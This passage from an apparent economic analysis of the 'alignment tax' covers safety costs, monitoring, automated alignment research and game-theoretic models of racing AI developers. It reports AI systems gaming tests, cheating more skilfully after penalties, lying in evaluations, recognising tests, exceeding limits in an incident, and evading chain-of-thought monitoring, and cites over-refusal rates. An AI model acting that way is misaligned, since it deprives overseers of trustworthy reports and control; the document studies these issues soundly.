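| Performance penalty | SAVeR² with training against wrongful refusals, 7 billion parameters, November 2026 | Same model before safety training, harmless prompts that look harmful | Refusals rise from 4.7% to 22.3% | Sun and colleagues |
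| Running cost | First filters on Claude, January 2025 | Running the model without filters | 23.7% more computation | *Constitutional Classifiers* |
| Running cost | Later filters on Claude, January 2026 | Running the model without filters | About 1% more computation | Anthropic |
| Running cost | OpenAI's monitoring, August 2026 | Computation for the monitored work | About 20% more computation | Constantin |
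| Fixed cost | Anthropic's safety work, July 2026 | All its computing power for AI research and development | About 6% | EconoTimes |
| Fixed cost | Anthropic's transfers of staff to safety and security, November 2026 | Earlier assignments | Dozens of people, then more than 100 | Mathur |
| Delay cost | Anthropic's wait before using a new model for research, November 2026 | Immediate use | 14 days | Scripps News |

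The percentages have different bases, so we can't add them directly. But suppose a company uses all the safety measures that take computing power. It devotes 60 percent of its computing power to research and development and 40 percent to customers, and uses a quarter of the total to run models that need monitoring. Safety research would take 3.6 percent of its computing power, the later filters 0.4 percent and monitoring 5 percent, or 9 percent in total. The true figure could be lower, because a company might already count some monitoring as safety research.

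Under the square-root rule in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, having 9 percent less computing power for research would slow the company's research by about 5 percent, so a year's progress would take about two and a half weeks longer. Suppose the company has one equally matched rival, and each month of delay cuts the company's odds of winning by 7 percent. The delay would then be worth accepting if it lowered the risk of disaster from 5 percent to below 2.9 percent.

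A developer that takes the danger seriously could reasonably pay this much without any agreement with its rivals. The reported costs are therefore evidence against the claim that competition makes all serious safety work unaffordable, but they are weaker evidence about whether a developer could afford enough of it to prevent a disaster.

### Developers adopt the measures they can afford

Suppose a developer is considering five safety measures that would raise its computing costs by 1, 2, 5, 30 and 60 percent, and it adopts only those that would add less than 10 percent. Anyone who studies its products will find that safety adds 8 percent to its computing costs, although all five measures would add 98 percent. The figure would be the same whether the two rejected measures were useless or were the only ones that could prevent a catastrophe.

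The costs we can observe are low partly because developers reject measures with high ones, which is a *selection effect*. *Alignment Pretraining* notes that developers are more likely to use a safety technique if it is easy to implement and does little harm to capabilities, and it advises researchers to design their techniques accordingly. Researchers may therefore favour such techniques before any company has to choose which ones to use.

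The history of Anthropic's filters illustrates this selection. Testers spent thousands of hours trying to break an early prototype, and it held up well. But it refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computation, according to the company's 2025 announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic developed a version that needed less computation, but its researchers later wrote that even the 23.7 percent increase had limited how practical that version was to deploy. The next design was more robust but added half as much computation again, which would have been an increase of about 36 percent. Anthropic kept working until it had a system that added about 1 percent, the only one of these figures that would appear in a survey of the filters now in use.

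In this case the cheapest system was also the most robust, so looking for lower costs did no harm. A developer faces a harder choice when it can't find a cheaper way to get the same protection. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes one example. A company can check a reasoning model by reading the steps it writes before answering. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it needs more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". A company that chooses the larger model avoids the tax, and its accounts won't show how much it saved by doing so.

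The largest penalties in the table have the opposite bias. The 31-point loss comes from a crude technique and overstates what a competent developer would have to give up. A company wouldn't want to sell a reasoning model that had lost half its accuracy, so it would look for another training method.

Researchers have also proposed much stronger measures, which the table leaves out, though their figures are illustrative or come from models. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, imagine a company that cuts capability research from 66 to 20 percent of its computing power, a far larger change than any in the table. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that makes room for extra safety research by serving its customers less, so that new capabilities arrive no later. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51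 percent in one version of the model and from 25 to 14 percent in another. More than half of the original risk remains in both, even though the reduction in service is large enough for customers to notice.

Developers can't yet estimate how much work some of the most useful safety measures would take. For example, a cautious developer would greatly value a test that could reliably show whether a model behaves differently when it knows nobody is testing it. Researchers don't yet know how to build one, so nobody can say whether it would take an afternoon or a year.

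## Will safety cost more as AI systems grow more capable?

Safety research has greatly reduced the resources some protections require, but the models that need protection keep getting more capable. Whether the alignment tax rises or falls depends largely on which improves faster, the protections or the models' capabilities.

### Two speeds

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes a developer's *capability frontier*, the most powerful systems it has built so far, from its *safety range*, the most powerful systems it could build safely. Safety research extends the range and reduces the resources needed to develop any given level of capability safely. If the frontier is about to exceed the range, the developer has to wait. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave with a weak torch, where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. The explorers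 can melt the slime with a heat lamp, but they must do so before they walk on.

Carlsmith's picture implies that racing raises the alignment tax if safety research can't keep up, though he doesn't claim this himself. Suppose a developer working at full speed gains 12 units of capability a year, while its safety range grows by 8. The next 12 units take a year if the developer ignores safety and 18 months if it stays within its safety range, a delay of six months. The other rows show what happens if competition doubles the speed of capability research.

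| Capability gained per year at full speed | Growth of safety range per year | Time to gain 12 units, ignoring safety | Time to gain 12 units safely | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| 24 | 8 | 6 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| 24 | 12 | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 24 | 16 | 6 months | 9 months | 3 months |

If capability research doubles its speed and safety research stays at its old speed, the delay doubles even though no safety problem has become harder. Safety research has to go 50 percent faster to keep the delay at six months, and even then the developer ends up further behind, because a rival at full speed gains 12 units in six months instead of 6. But if safety research also doubles its speed, the delay halves. So the effect of a race depends on whether the things that speed up capability research, above all AI that does research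 itself, speed up safety research as much.

### Why the tax could rise

Constantin (2026) writes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in September 2026, where an agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself. If a person needs an hour to check each agent-workday of output, checking 3.1 agent-workdays takes just over three hours. At eight agent-workdays, checking fills an eight-hour day, and any further output has to wait or go unchecked.

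This bottleneck is probably tighter in alignment research. Capability researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know how a powerful model will behave when it could do serious harm, but they can't safely put it in that position to find out. They have to judge what indirect evidence implies, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*.

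Suppose a capability project and an alignment project each take 100 days, including 5 days of human judgement for the capability project and 20 for the alignment project. If AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the capability project takes 14.5 days and the alignment project takes 28. Both are much faster, but the alignment project now takes almost twice as long as the capability project.

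Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for deceptive behaviour as "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

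Copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Suppose each of three safety tests misses a dangerous model 10 percent of the time. If the tests fail independently, all three miss it once in a thousand cases, but if they share a single blind spot, all three miss it once in ten. A developer that wrongly assumed the tests were independent would release the model in good faith. Its alignment tax would look low because it never paid for the work that could have found the problem.

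OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks one of the company's main safeguards is already weakening. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors the reasoning that its models write out before they act. The company rewards the results of this reasoning but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI does have to supervise. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down.

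Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. He gives no figures for the decline in that confidence, so outsiders can't tell how fast it is happening, though he hopes new techniques can reverse it. He also considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A company can therefore get better at aligning its models while finding it harder to confirm that it has succeeded. The alignment tax would then be mostly delay, since the company would have a finished model that it couldn't yet justify using.

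Beyond some level of capability there may be no safe method at all, and the alignment tax would jump to 100 percent. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). That doesn't show that no plan is possible. A developer tracking the tax might not see such a limit coming, because reading a model's reasoning stays easy until the model no longer needs to write it down.

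The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt believes the existential risk from misalignment depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he estimates that international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce it to 7 percent. If he is right, the alignment tax is high, but accepting it could still avoid most of the danger.

### Why the tax could fall

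Customers want an assistant that does what they ask, so companies would pay for some alignment even if they did not fear disaster. Pachocki calls this kind of alignment *goal alignment*. He points out that progress in alignment has often come with progress in capability, as with training on human feedback.

He distinguishes this from *value alignment*, which is whether a model acts on good principles in unfamiliar situations or when its instructions conflict. Customers have much less chance to notice and reward value alignment. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents respected one limit by not manipulating people to gain access, but they did other things that were clearly out of bounds. Customers may therefore pay for the part of alignment that shows up in ordinary use and leave developers to bear most of the cost of the rest.

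Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He had been nervous earlier in 2025, when models trained heavily with reinforcement learning cheated on coding tests and lied in evaluations. His optimism rests mainly on automated audits. In these, one model tries to get another to misbehave, for instance by threatening to shut it down, and a third model judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better in these audits than the models Anthropic had released four months earlier, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better still two months later. Some extra training data and prompts were enough to reduce one group of failures, called *agentic misalignment*, to practically zero.

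AI tools had also reduced the labor that alignment research required. In an informal poll around the release of Opus 4.5, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI assistants. If the smaller teams with AI could do as much work as the full teams without it, the tools made each person about 11 to 33 percent more productive.

Leike says this progress happened "on easy mode", because people can still understand what the models produce. He considers the alignment of superintelligence unsolved and reports little progress on tasks where people can't reliably judge the answer. But he thinks that instead of solving that problem directly, people could build an AI researcher about as good as they are, make sure they can trust it, and have it work on aligning its successors. Alignment researchers should be able to follow its work, since it would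 be in their own field.

A commenter on Leike's post objects that every part of a research project involves small judgements, from how to structure the code to what to plot, so people can't simply pick out the doubtful parts and check those. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith suggests partly getting around this by starting with AI that runs experiments and using it to test and improve methods for evaluating harder work.

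### An experiment with AI researchers

Anthropic has begun to test how much alignment research AI can do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that AI agents outperformed people at devising ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Then, in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which covers ten common failures, including deception, jailbreaks and agreeing with a user's false beliefs.

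For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received its scores, and kept trying for up to 48 hours. The agents could see each other's results, but they were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use data from the benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each method closed, or (new score − original score)/(1 − original score). They combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so the agents had to make progress on every benchmark. A method that closed 64 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 4 percent on another would get √(0.64 × 0.04), or 16 percent, compared with 34 percent under an ordinary average. Chen and colleagues also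 disqualified any method that significantly worsened the model's results in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the agents' leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the people received $150 an hour.

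The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct one. The human researchers couldn't test and refine their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top-scoring one would look about 5 points better than it was.

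In another experiment, closer to Leike's plan, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on that data, the early version scored 65 percent in an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 examples, although the early version had already learned from some alignment data.

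These results apply to failures that researchers already know how to measure, and the paper's later title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, makes this clearer. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how companies make models more capable. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

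### Research that can't be hurried

Half-hour experiments suit AI researchers very well, but Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. If five agents split 150 five-day trials equally and each ran its share one at a time, the work would take 150 days. A company with enough chips could run every trial at once and finish in five days, but then no trial could build on the results of another.

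AI help with safety research may also arrive late. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts no clear gap between the first AI capable of expert research and the widespread use of powerful agents, so automated researchers may have no time to prepare before those agents are in wide use. It also expects safety to come from many overlapping protections, which take a lot of work before and after release, rather than from one brilliant idea that an AI scientist might find. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, considers automated alignment research extremely valuable but adds that the amount of time automated researchers have still matters.

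Cheap AI labour could therefore lower the financial cost of safety work while the delay it causes stays the same or grows. A wealthy developer in a close race would gain little from the savings.

### Fewer faults or better-hidden ones

Christiano says in lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Suppose a model cheats on 10 percent of its tasks and its developer detects 80 percent of the cheating. The developer then sees cheating on 8 percent of tasks and misses it on 2 percent. After more training, the model cheats on 4 percent of tasks, but so skilfully that the developer detects a quarter of it, seeing cheating on 1 percent of tasks and missing it on 3 percent. The training has reduced visible cheating by seven-eighths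 at little expense, but hidden cheating has risen by half.

Better results in the usual audits are consistent with both a falling alignment tax and this less reassuring explanation. Even *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, describes most current models as pretty well aligned. More useful evidence would come from situations where the two explanations predict different results.

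One such situation is a test the developer hasn't trained for. If alignment is really improving, the gains should carry over, as they did to the unseen benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' experiment. But those benchmarks covered the same ten failures, and when the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. A harder test would check for failures nobody had identified when the model was trained. It would also have to resemble how people use the model, because Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce less aligned solutions than single agents.

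Researchers can also check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, and the finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. This is evidence for Leike's side, since a model that had been hiding its faults should have looked worse once it was less aware of being tested. The evidence depends on Anthropic being able to measure that awareness, which may become harder with more capable models.

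Developers could measure more directly how hard hidden failures are to detect by planting faults. One team would train a model to misbehave in rare circumstances, and another would try to find the problem without knowing what it was. If the second team needed more hours of searching with each new generation of models, or missed more faults, the alignment tax from hidden failures would be rising, even if known failures were becoming easier to fix. Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so success at finding planted faults would be less informative than failure.

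Failures in real use matter most, provided that researchers compare them with the amount of use and record whether earlier tests had predicted them. The Hugging Face incident fits the pessimistic view fairly well, because the agents' training worked in one respect and failed in others, but a single incident can't establish a trend. If agents did far more work each year and caused fewer serious surprises, that would be strong evidence that the tax was falling for hidden failures too.

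## Can rivals hold back without a binding agreement?

Rivals may be able to bear even a high alignment tax if each expects the others to bear it too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down together was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take this to mean that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same. They built two models of how far such companies could hold back without enforcement.

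### Repeated choices

In a prisoner's dilemma that two developers play only once, a promise to be careful achieves nothing, but real developers can keep watching each other and change course. Suppose two companies decide every month whether to race or hold back. Each earns 10 if both hold back and 6 if both race. If only one races, it earns 14 and the other earns 2. Each company announces that it will hold back until the other races, and then race every month after that.

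A company that cheats gains 4 a month until its rival notices, and loses 4 a month afterwards. It ends up worse off by the third month if the rival notices after one month, but stays ahead for nearly a year if the rival takes six. Rivals can therefore hold back without a court or treaty, but only if they notice cheating quickly and care enough about later profits.

Rivals also need not to know when the race will end. If both knew it would end in December, neither would have anything to lose by racing that month. Each would then expect the other to race in December whatever happened in November, so neither would have a reason to hold back in November either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, back to the start.

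### Three levels of danger

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Unlike the companies in Gan's takeoff model, they can therefore respond to each other along the way.

- *g* is the speed at which safety research raises the level of capability that is safe to build. It lies between 0 and 1, and the firms can't change it.
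- *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit.
- *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers its profit. It is smaller than *α*, so both firms' profits grow when both race.

In this model, there is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within the safe level. If that firm goes above it, a disaster could happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove this danger until safety research has caught up. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, exactly at the safe limit.

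Suppose *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5. The model has no natural unit of time, but if one unit is ten years, a racing firm whose rival stands still increases its profit by 22 percent a year. If both firms race, each increases its profit by about 11 percent a year.

Suppose the firms are level and at the safe limit. If both race instead of pacing, each advances faster by 1 − *g*, so their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), or 0.5. But racing also exposes them to the hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives. If the hazard is below 0.5, they would rather race together than pace together. No threat can then keep them pacing permanently, because a firm that stops pacing does at least as well as it would if both raced.

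Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and expects its rival to race regardless. The leader can keep the most advanced system within the safe limit for a while by pacing until the rival catches up. But it gives up its own progress without slowing its rival, and so loses (1 − *g*)*α*, or 1.0. It will hold back alone only if the hazard is above 1.0.

When the hazard is below 0.5, only racing is an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1.0, a range that includes 0.9, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Above 1.0, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing regardless of what the rival does is not. If a unit is ten years, the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0 correspond to yearly risks of about 5 and 10 percent, and a hazard of 0.9 to about 9 percent.

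The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)*β*, the harm a firm avoids when its rival also holds back. Stronger competition for profits widens this middle region, because the more firms harm each other, the less they gain when both race.

The hazard doesn't have to be constant. If it grows as capability gets further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same to a firm at the safe limit. This is

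1/*R* − (*r* − *α* + *β*),

where *R* is the value of racing forever, measured against the firm's current profit, and *r* is the discount rate. In their example *r* is 3 and *R* is 0.345, so the effective hazard is 2.9 − 2 = 0.9. The actual hazard in that example starts at zero and would reach 3.2 after one unit of racing, but the firms discount later profits so heavily that the early, safer part of the race counts most.

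### The delay tax sets the cutoffs

Both cutoffs contain 1 − *g*, the share of possible progress a firm gives up by staying safe. This share measures the delay part of the alignment tax. Only the speed of safety research varies in the table, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and a constant hazard of 0.9 throughout.

| Speed of safety research (*g*) | Progress given up (1 − *g*) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | What happens at a hazard of 0.9 |
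|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.95 | 1.9 | Only racing is an equilibrium |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 | Pacing is an equilibrium, racing is not |

The larger the alignment tax, the greater the hazard must be before rivals can sustain restraint. Research that shortens the delay caused by alignment work can therefore make restraint possible without an agreement.

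This has a limit if the hazard rises with the gap between capability and safety. As *g* approaches 1, a racing firm gets ahead of safety only slowly, so racing becomes less dangerous as well as less profitable. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard rises gradually enough with the gap, racing remains an equilibrium however close safety research comes to full speed.

### Slowing down first

In the middle region, one firm has to slow down first. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm is at the safe limit, 0.1 units of capability ahead of the other. The leader slows to the speed of safety research, and the other firm takes 0.2 units of time to catch up.

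If the follower then keeps racing, the leader has to resume racing without its lead, and slowing down is worth 0.340 to it, compared with 0.345 for racing from the start. If the follower slows down too once it has caught up, slowing down is worth 0.370 to the leader by the paper's formulas. The leader risks losing 1.5 percent for a possible gain of 7 percent, so it should slow down if it thinks the follower is at least 17 percent likely to reciprocate. In the earlier example based on Askell and colleagues' formula, a company needed to think its rival was more than two-thirds likely to wait. The leader needs much less trust here because it can resume racing as soon as it sees that the follower hasn't slowed down.

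Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either firm departs from the agreed speed. The threat deters departures because such a race would be ruinous. With a constant hazard in the middle region, it is also credible, because racing is a firm's best response to a rival that races.

But restraint has to begin in time. Suppose two evenly matched firms have already passed the safe limit, and the hazard is 0.9 until safety catches up. The paper's formulas imply that they will pause only if catching up takes at most 0.124 units, or about 15 months if a unit is ten years. Otherwise they prefer to keep racing, because they would be exposed to the danger for the whole pause without earning more. At a hazard of 0.55, they would pause only if catching up took about two months or less.

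Cooperation between firms is not necessarily safe, either. Fudenberg and Koh show that if two firms are patient enough, taking turns to race can earn both more than pacing does, even though it exposes them to disaster.

### Cheating with hidden models

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately, but in practice companies use new models internally before they release them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which a model becomes visible, and starts to produce profit and risk, only after a fixed lag, *L*, so a firm can race in secret for that long. By the time its rival sees the first of the new models and starts racing too, the cheating firm has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps because both firms now advance at the same speed.

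With the values used above and a constant hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth

0.417 − 0.072*e*<sup>−2.4*L*</sup>,

while pacing is worth 0.4. Without a lag, cheating is worth only 0.345. It becomes as good as pacing at a lag of 0.61 units, or about six years if a unit is ten years, so a company that kept its models internal for six months would do no harm to restraint.

The longest lag that still permits pacing depends heavily on the hazard. It is two years at a hazard of 0.7 and five months at 0.55. The three hazards considered here correspond to yearly risks of 8.6, 6.8 and 5.4 percent, and nobody can estimate the real risk precisely enough to tell them apart. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, but it can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper one, because a firm then has reason to stay safe whatever its rival does.

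Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts who track their research from the inside. A company might gain by letting its rivals learn about its unreleased models this way, because the rivals would have less reason to fear a secret lead.

A lag that is short enough today may later be too long. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that chips accumulate during a pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a cheater can make the same progress. In an example with two rival powers, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it cheated two years later. Under these assumptions, voluntary restraint can last about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

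### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good. Fudenberg and Koh defend this assumption in an August 2026 revision, arguing that a company that disbands its teams and gives up its infrastructure may find it too costly to start again. The danger in the model comes from developing the technology rather than using it, and it ends once both firms have stopped. Neither firm can threaten to resume the race after stopping, which is the threat that sustains pacing in the other model.

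Even so, the firms don't race forever if each sees at once when the other stops and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from further progress. They go at least as far as a firm would if its rival had never made any progress. They go no further than a firm would if its rival stood still from that moment on, which is the assumption that makes continuing look most profitable. At that upper limit, each firm knows that if it stops, the other will see this and have no reason to continue. The upper limit also holds with more than two firms.

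These bounds can still allow a great deal of danger. In one of the paper's examples, firms compete for market share with a technology that becomes more hazardous as it advances. With the paper's standard values, they stop somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5 units of progress. The probability of disaster before they stop is 44 percent at the lower bound and 78 percent at the upper bound. If better technology didn't win market share, both bounds would be 1.0 and the probability would be 22 percent.

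If a firm stops and its rival takes a long time to find out, the firm loses profits while the danger continues, and never stopping can become an equilibrium. With fast enough detection, both firms eventually stop. But each would prefer to stop second, so they can go past the upper limit while waiting for each other.

### Three zones of trust

Fudenberg and Koh then also suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. *Trust* here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

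In the paper's numerical example, if one unit of time is a year, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 65 percent a year and its rival's progress cuts that profit by 22 percent. A year of development carries a 63 percent risk of disaster. If firms take two years on average to find out that a rival has stopped, the paper's formulas give three zones.

- If trust is below 9 percent, no firm ever stops and disaster is certain.
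- If trust is between 9 and 17 percent, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which nobody stops.
- If trust is above 17 percent, stopping first becomes worthwhile when the rival seems unlikely to do so, which limits how often two rational firms can race forever. At a trust of 50 percent, the probability of that is at most 4 percent.

Such low trust is enough only because the technology is so dangerous. If the risk were 45 percent a year instead of 63, neither firm would stop unless trust were at least 38 percent. Below a risk of 39 percent a year, both firms would keep racing even with perfect trust, because the profit from progress would outweigh the danger. The danger has to be this large to justify stopping because a firm that stops forever gives up all further progress, which is the largest possible delay tax.

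### Why faster detection can hurt before it helps

The next table shows why faster detection doesn't always make stopping easier. It uses the same example, with trust at 8.3 percent, and lists what each course of action is worth to a rational firm, in years of the firm's current profit.

| Average time to detect a stop | Stop when a rational rival also stops | Race until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop before a rival that is waiting for proof | Race forever |
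|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

Faster detection can eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop together. When a firm needs three years to detect that its rival has stopped, waiting for proof takes so long that the firm does better to stop on the date when it expects a rational rival to stop. When detection takes one year, it does better to wait. But if both firms wait, neither stops, and neither has reason to go first because stopping first is worth less than racing forever.

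In this example, the early stopping equilibrium disappears when rivals take less than about 28 months, on average, to find out that a firm has stopped. Stopping first becomes worth more than racing only when that average delay falls below about 7 months, because a rational rival will then soon find out and follow. At six months the advantage is still small, and two rational firms could race forever with a probability of up to 90 percent. Cutting the delay to one month lowers that limit to 38 percent.

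In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster detection makes cheating less rewarding because it exposes a firm that is racing. But in *Racing to Ruin*, it confirms that a firm has stopped, so the other firm loses less by waiting to see what happens. Inspectors would therefore help most if they reported quickly and if companies could resume development when a rival didn't stop too.

### How the assumptions affect the answer

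Considering only two firms makes restraint look easier than it is. If each rival is independently 80 percent likely to hold back, a company with four rivals has only a 41 percent chance that all of them will. More competitors also worsen incentives in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where firms race for a prize with negative value if there are enough of them.

Rivals may also differ in strength. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and finds a case where the frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the laggard races. It also finds counterparts to the region where only racing is stable and to the region where both sides would prefer a joint pause but fear being exploited.

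Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume that firms know the hazard and agree on it. Suppose instead that the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, and that one firm estimates the hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.4. The less worried firm races. The more worried firm would be willing to pace if its rival did, but its best response to a racing rival is to race. The least worried firm can therefore lead all the others to race.

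The cutoffs may also be much higher in a fast-growing industry. If a company's own progress doubles its profit every year, its rival's progress does half as much damage in proportional terms, and safety research moves half as fast as capability research, the cutoffs become yearly risks of about 16 and 29 percent. Racing would then be the only equilibrium for companies that put the risk at 2 percent a year, unless safety research could move at least 94 percent as fast as capability research.

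Neither model allows anyone else to enter the race. If two leading firms held back, a third could catch up, pass the safe limit and keep going, and at a hazard of 0.9 the first two would then race as well. This is a serious omission because some developers of open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier.

The models also assume that profits grow smoothly and that there is always a later period in which to punish a company that cheats. If one company could gain a decisive advantage by reaching some level of capability first, its rivals' threat to resume racing would deter it less and less as that level came near, which is probably also when the systems would be most dangerous.

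The assumption that firms care only about profit, by contrast, makes pacing look harder, because a disaster costs these firms only their future earnings. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to society, and the people who run AI companies presumably don't want to die. But leaders who think a rival's victory would itself be a disaster might still refuse to wait for that rival to catch up.

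Many omissions make restraint look too easy, and they concern central features of the AI industry. The cutoffs are therefore more useful for showing what restraint depends on than for predicting whether particular companies will hold back.

### What expectations can achieve

Companies in the middle region can restrain themselves without anyone to punish violations, as long as each believes the others will do the same. An agreement would then need to be believable and easy to observe more than enforceable, because no company would want to be the first to break it. A leader could announce that it will slow down, let outsiders verify this, and say in advance that it will speed up again if its rivals don't follow.

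Beliefs can sustain the race in the same way. A company that believes racing is inevitable will race, which gives its rivals good reason to believe the same. Both equilibria are stable, and the model doesn't determine which one the firms will reach.

The results of Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment with people are not very encouraging. Two players did better if both stayed Safe than if both stayed Unsafe once the maximum risk exceeded about 13 percent. Yet participants chose Unsafe more than half the time even when the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. This shows that people can repeatedly miss an outcome that would be better for both. The experiment doesn't reproduce the middle region, however, because a single Unsafe choice could pay off.

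Below the lower cutoff, a company would race even if it were certain that its rivals would pace, so more confidence in them doesn't help. Permanent restraint would then require something that changes the payoffs, such as a fine for racing, or safety research fast enough to lower the cutoff.

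## Has competition made AI companies cut safety?

Anthropic has publicly cited competition as a reason for dropping a safety commitment. In 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it won't promise to follow those recommendations if its rivals don't.

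Anthropic's explanation closely resembles the argument for coordination. The company writes that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful company could no longer contribute much to safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

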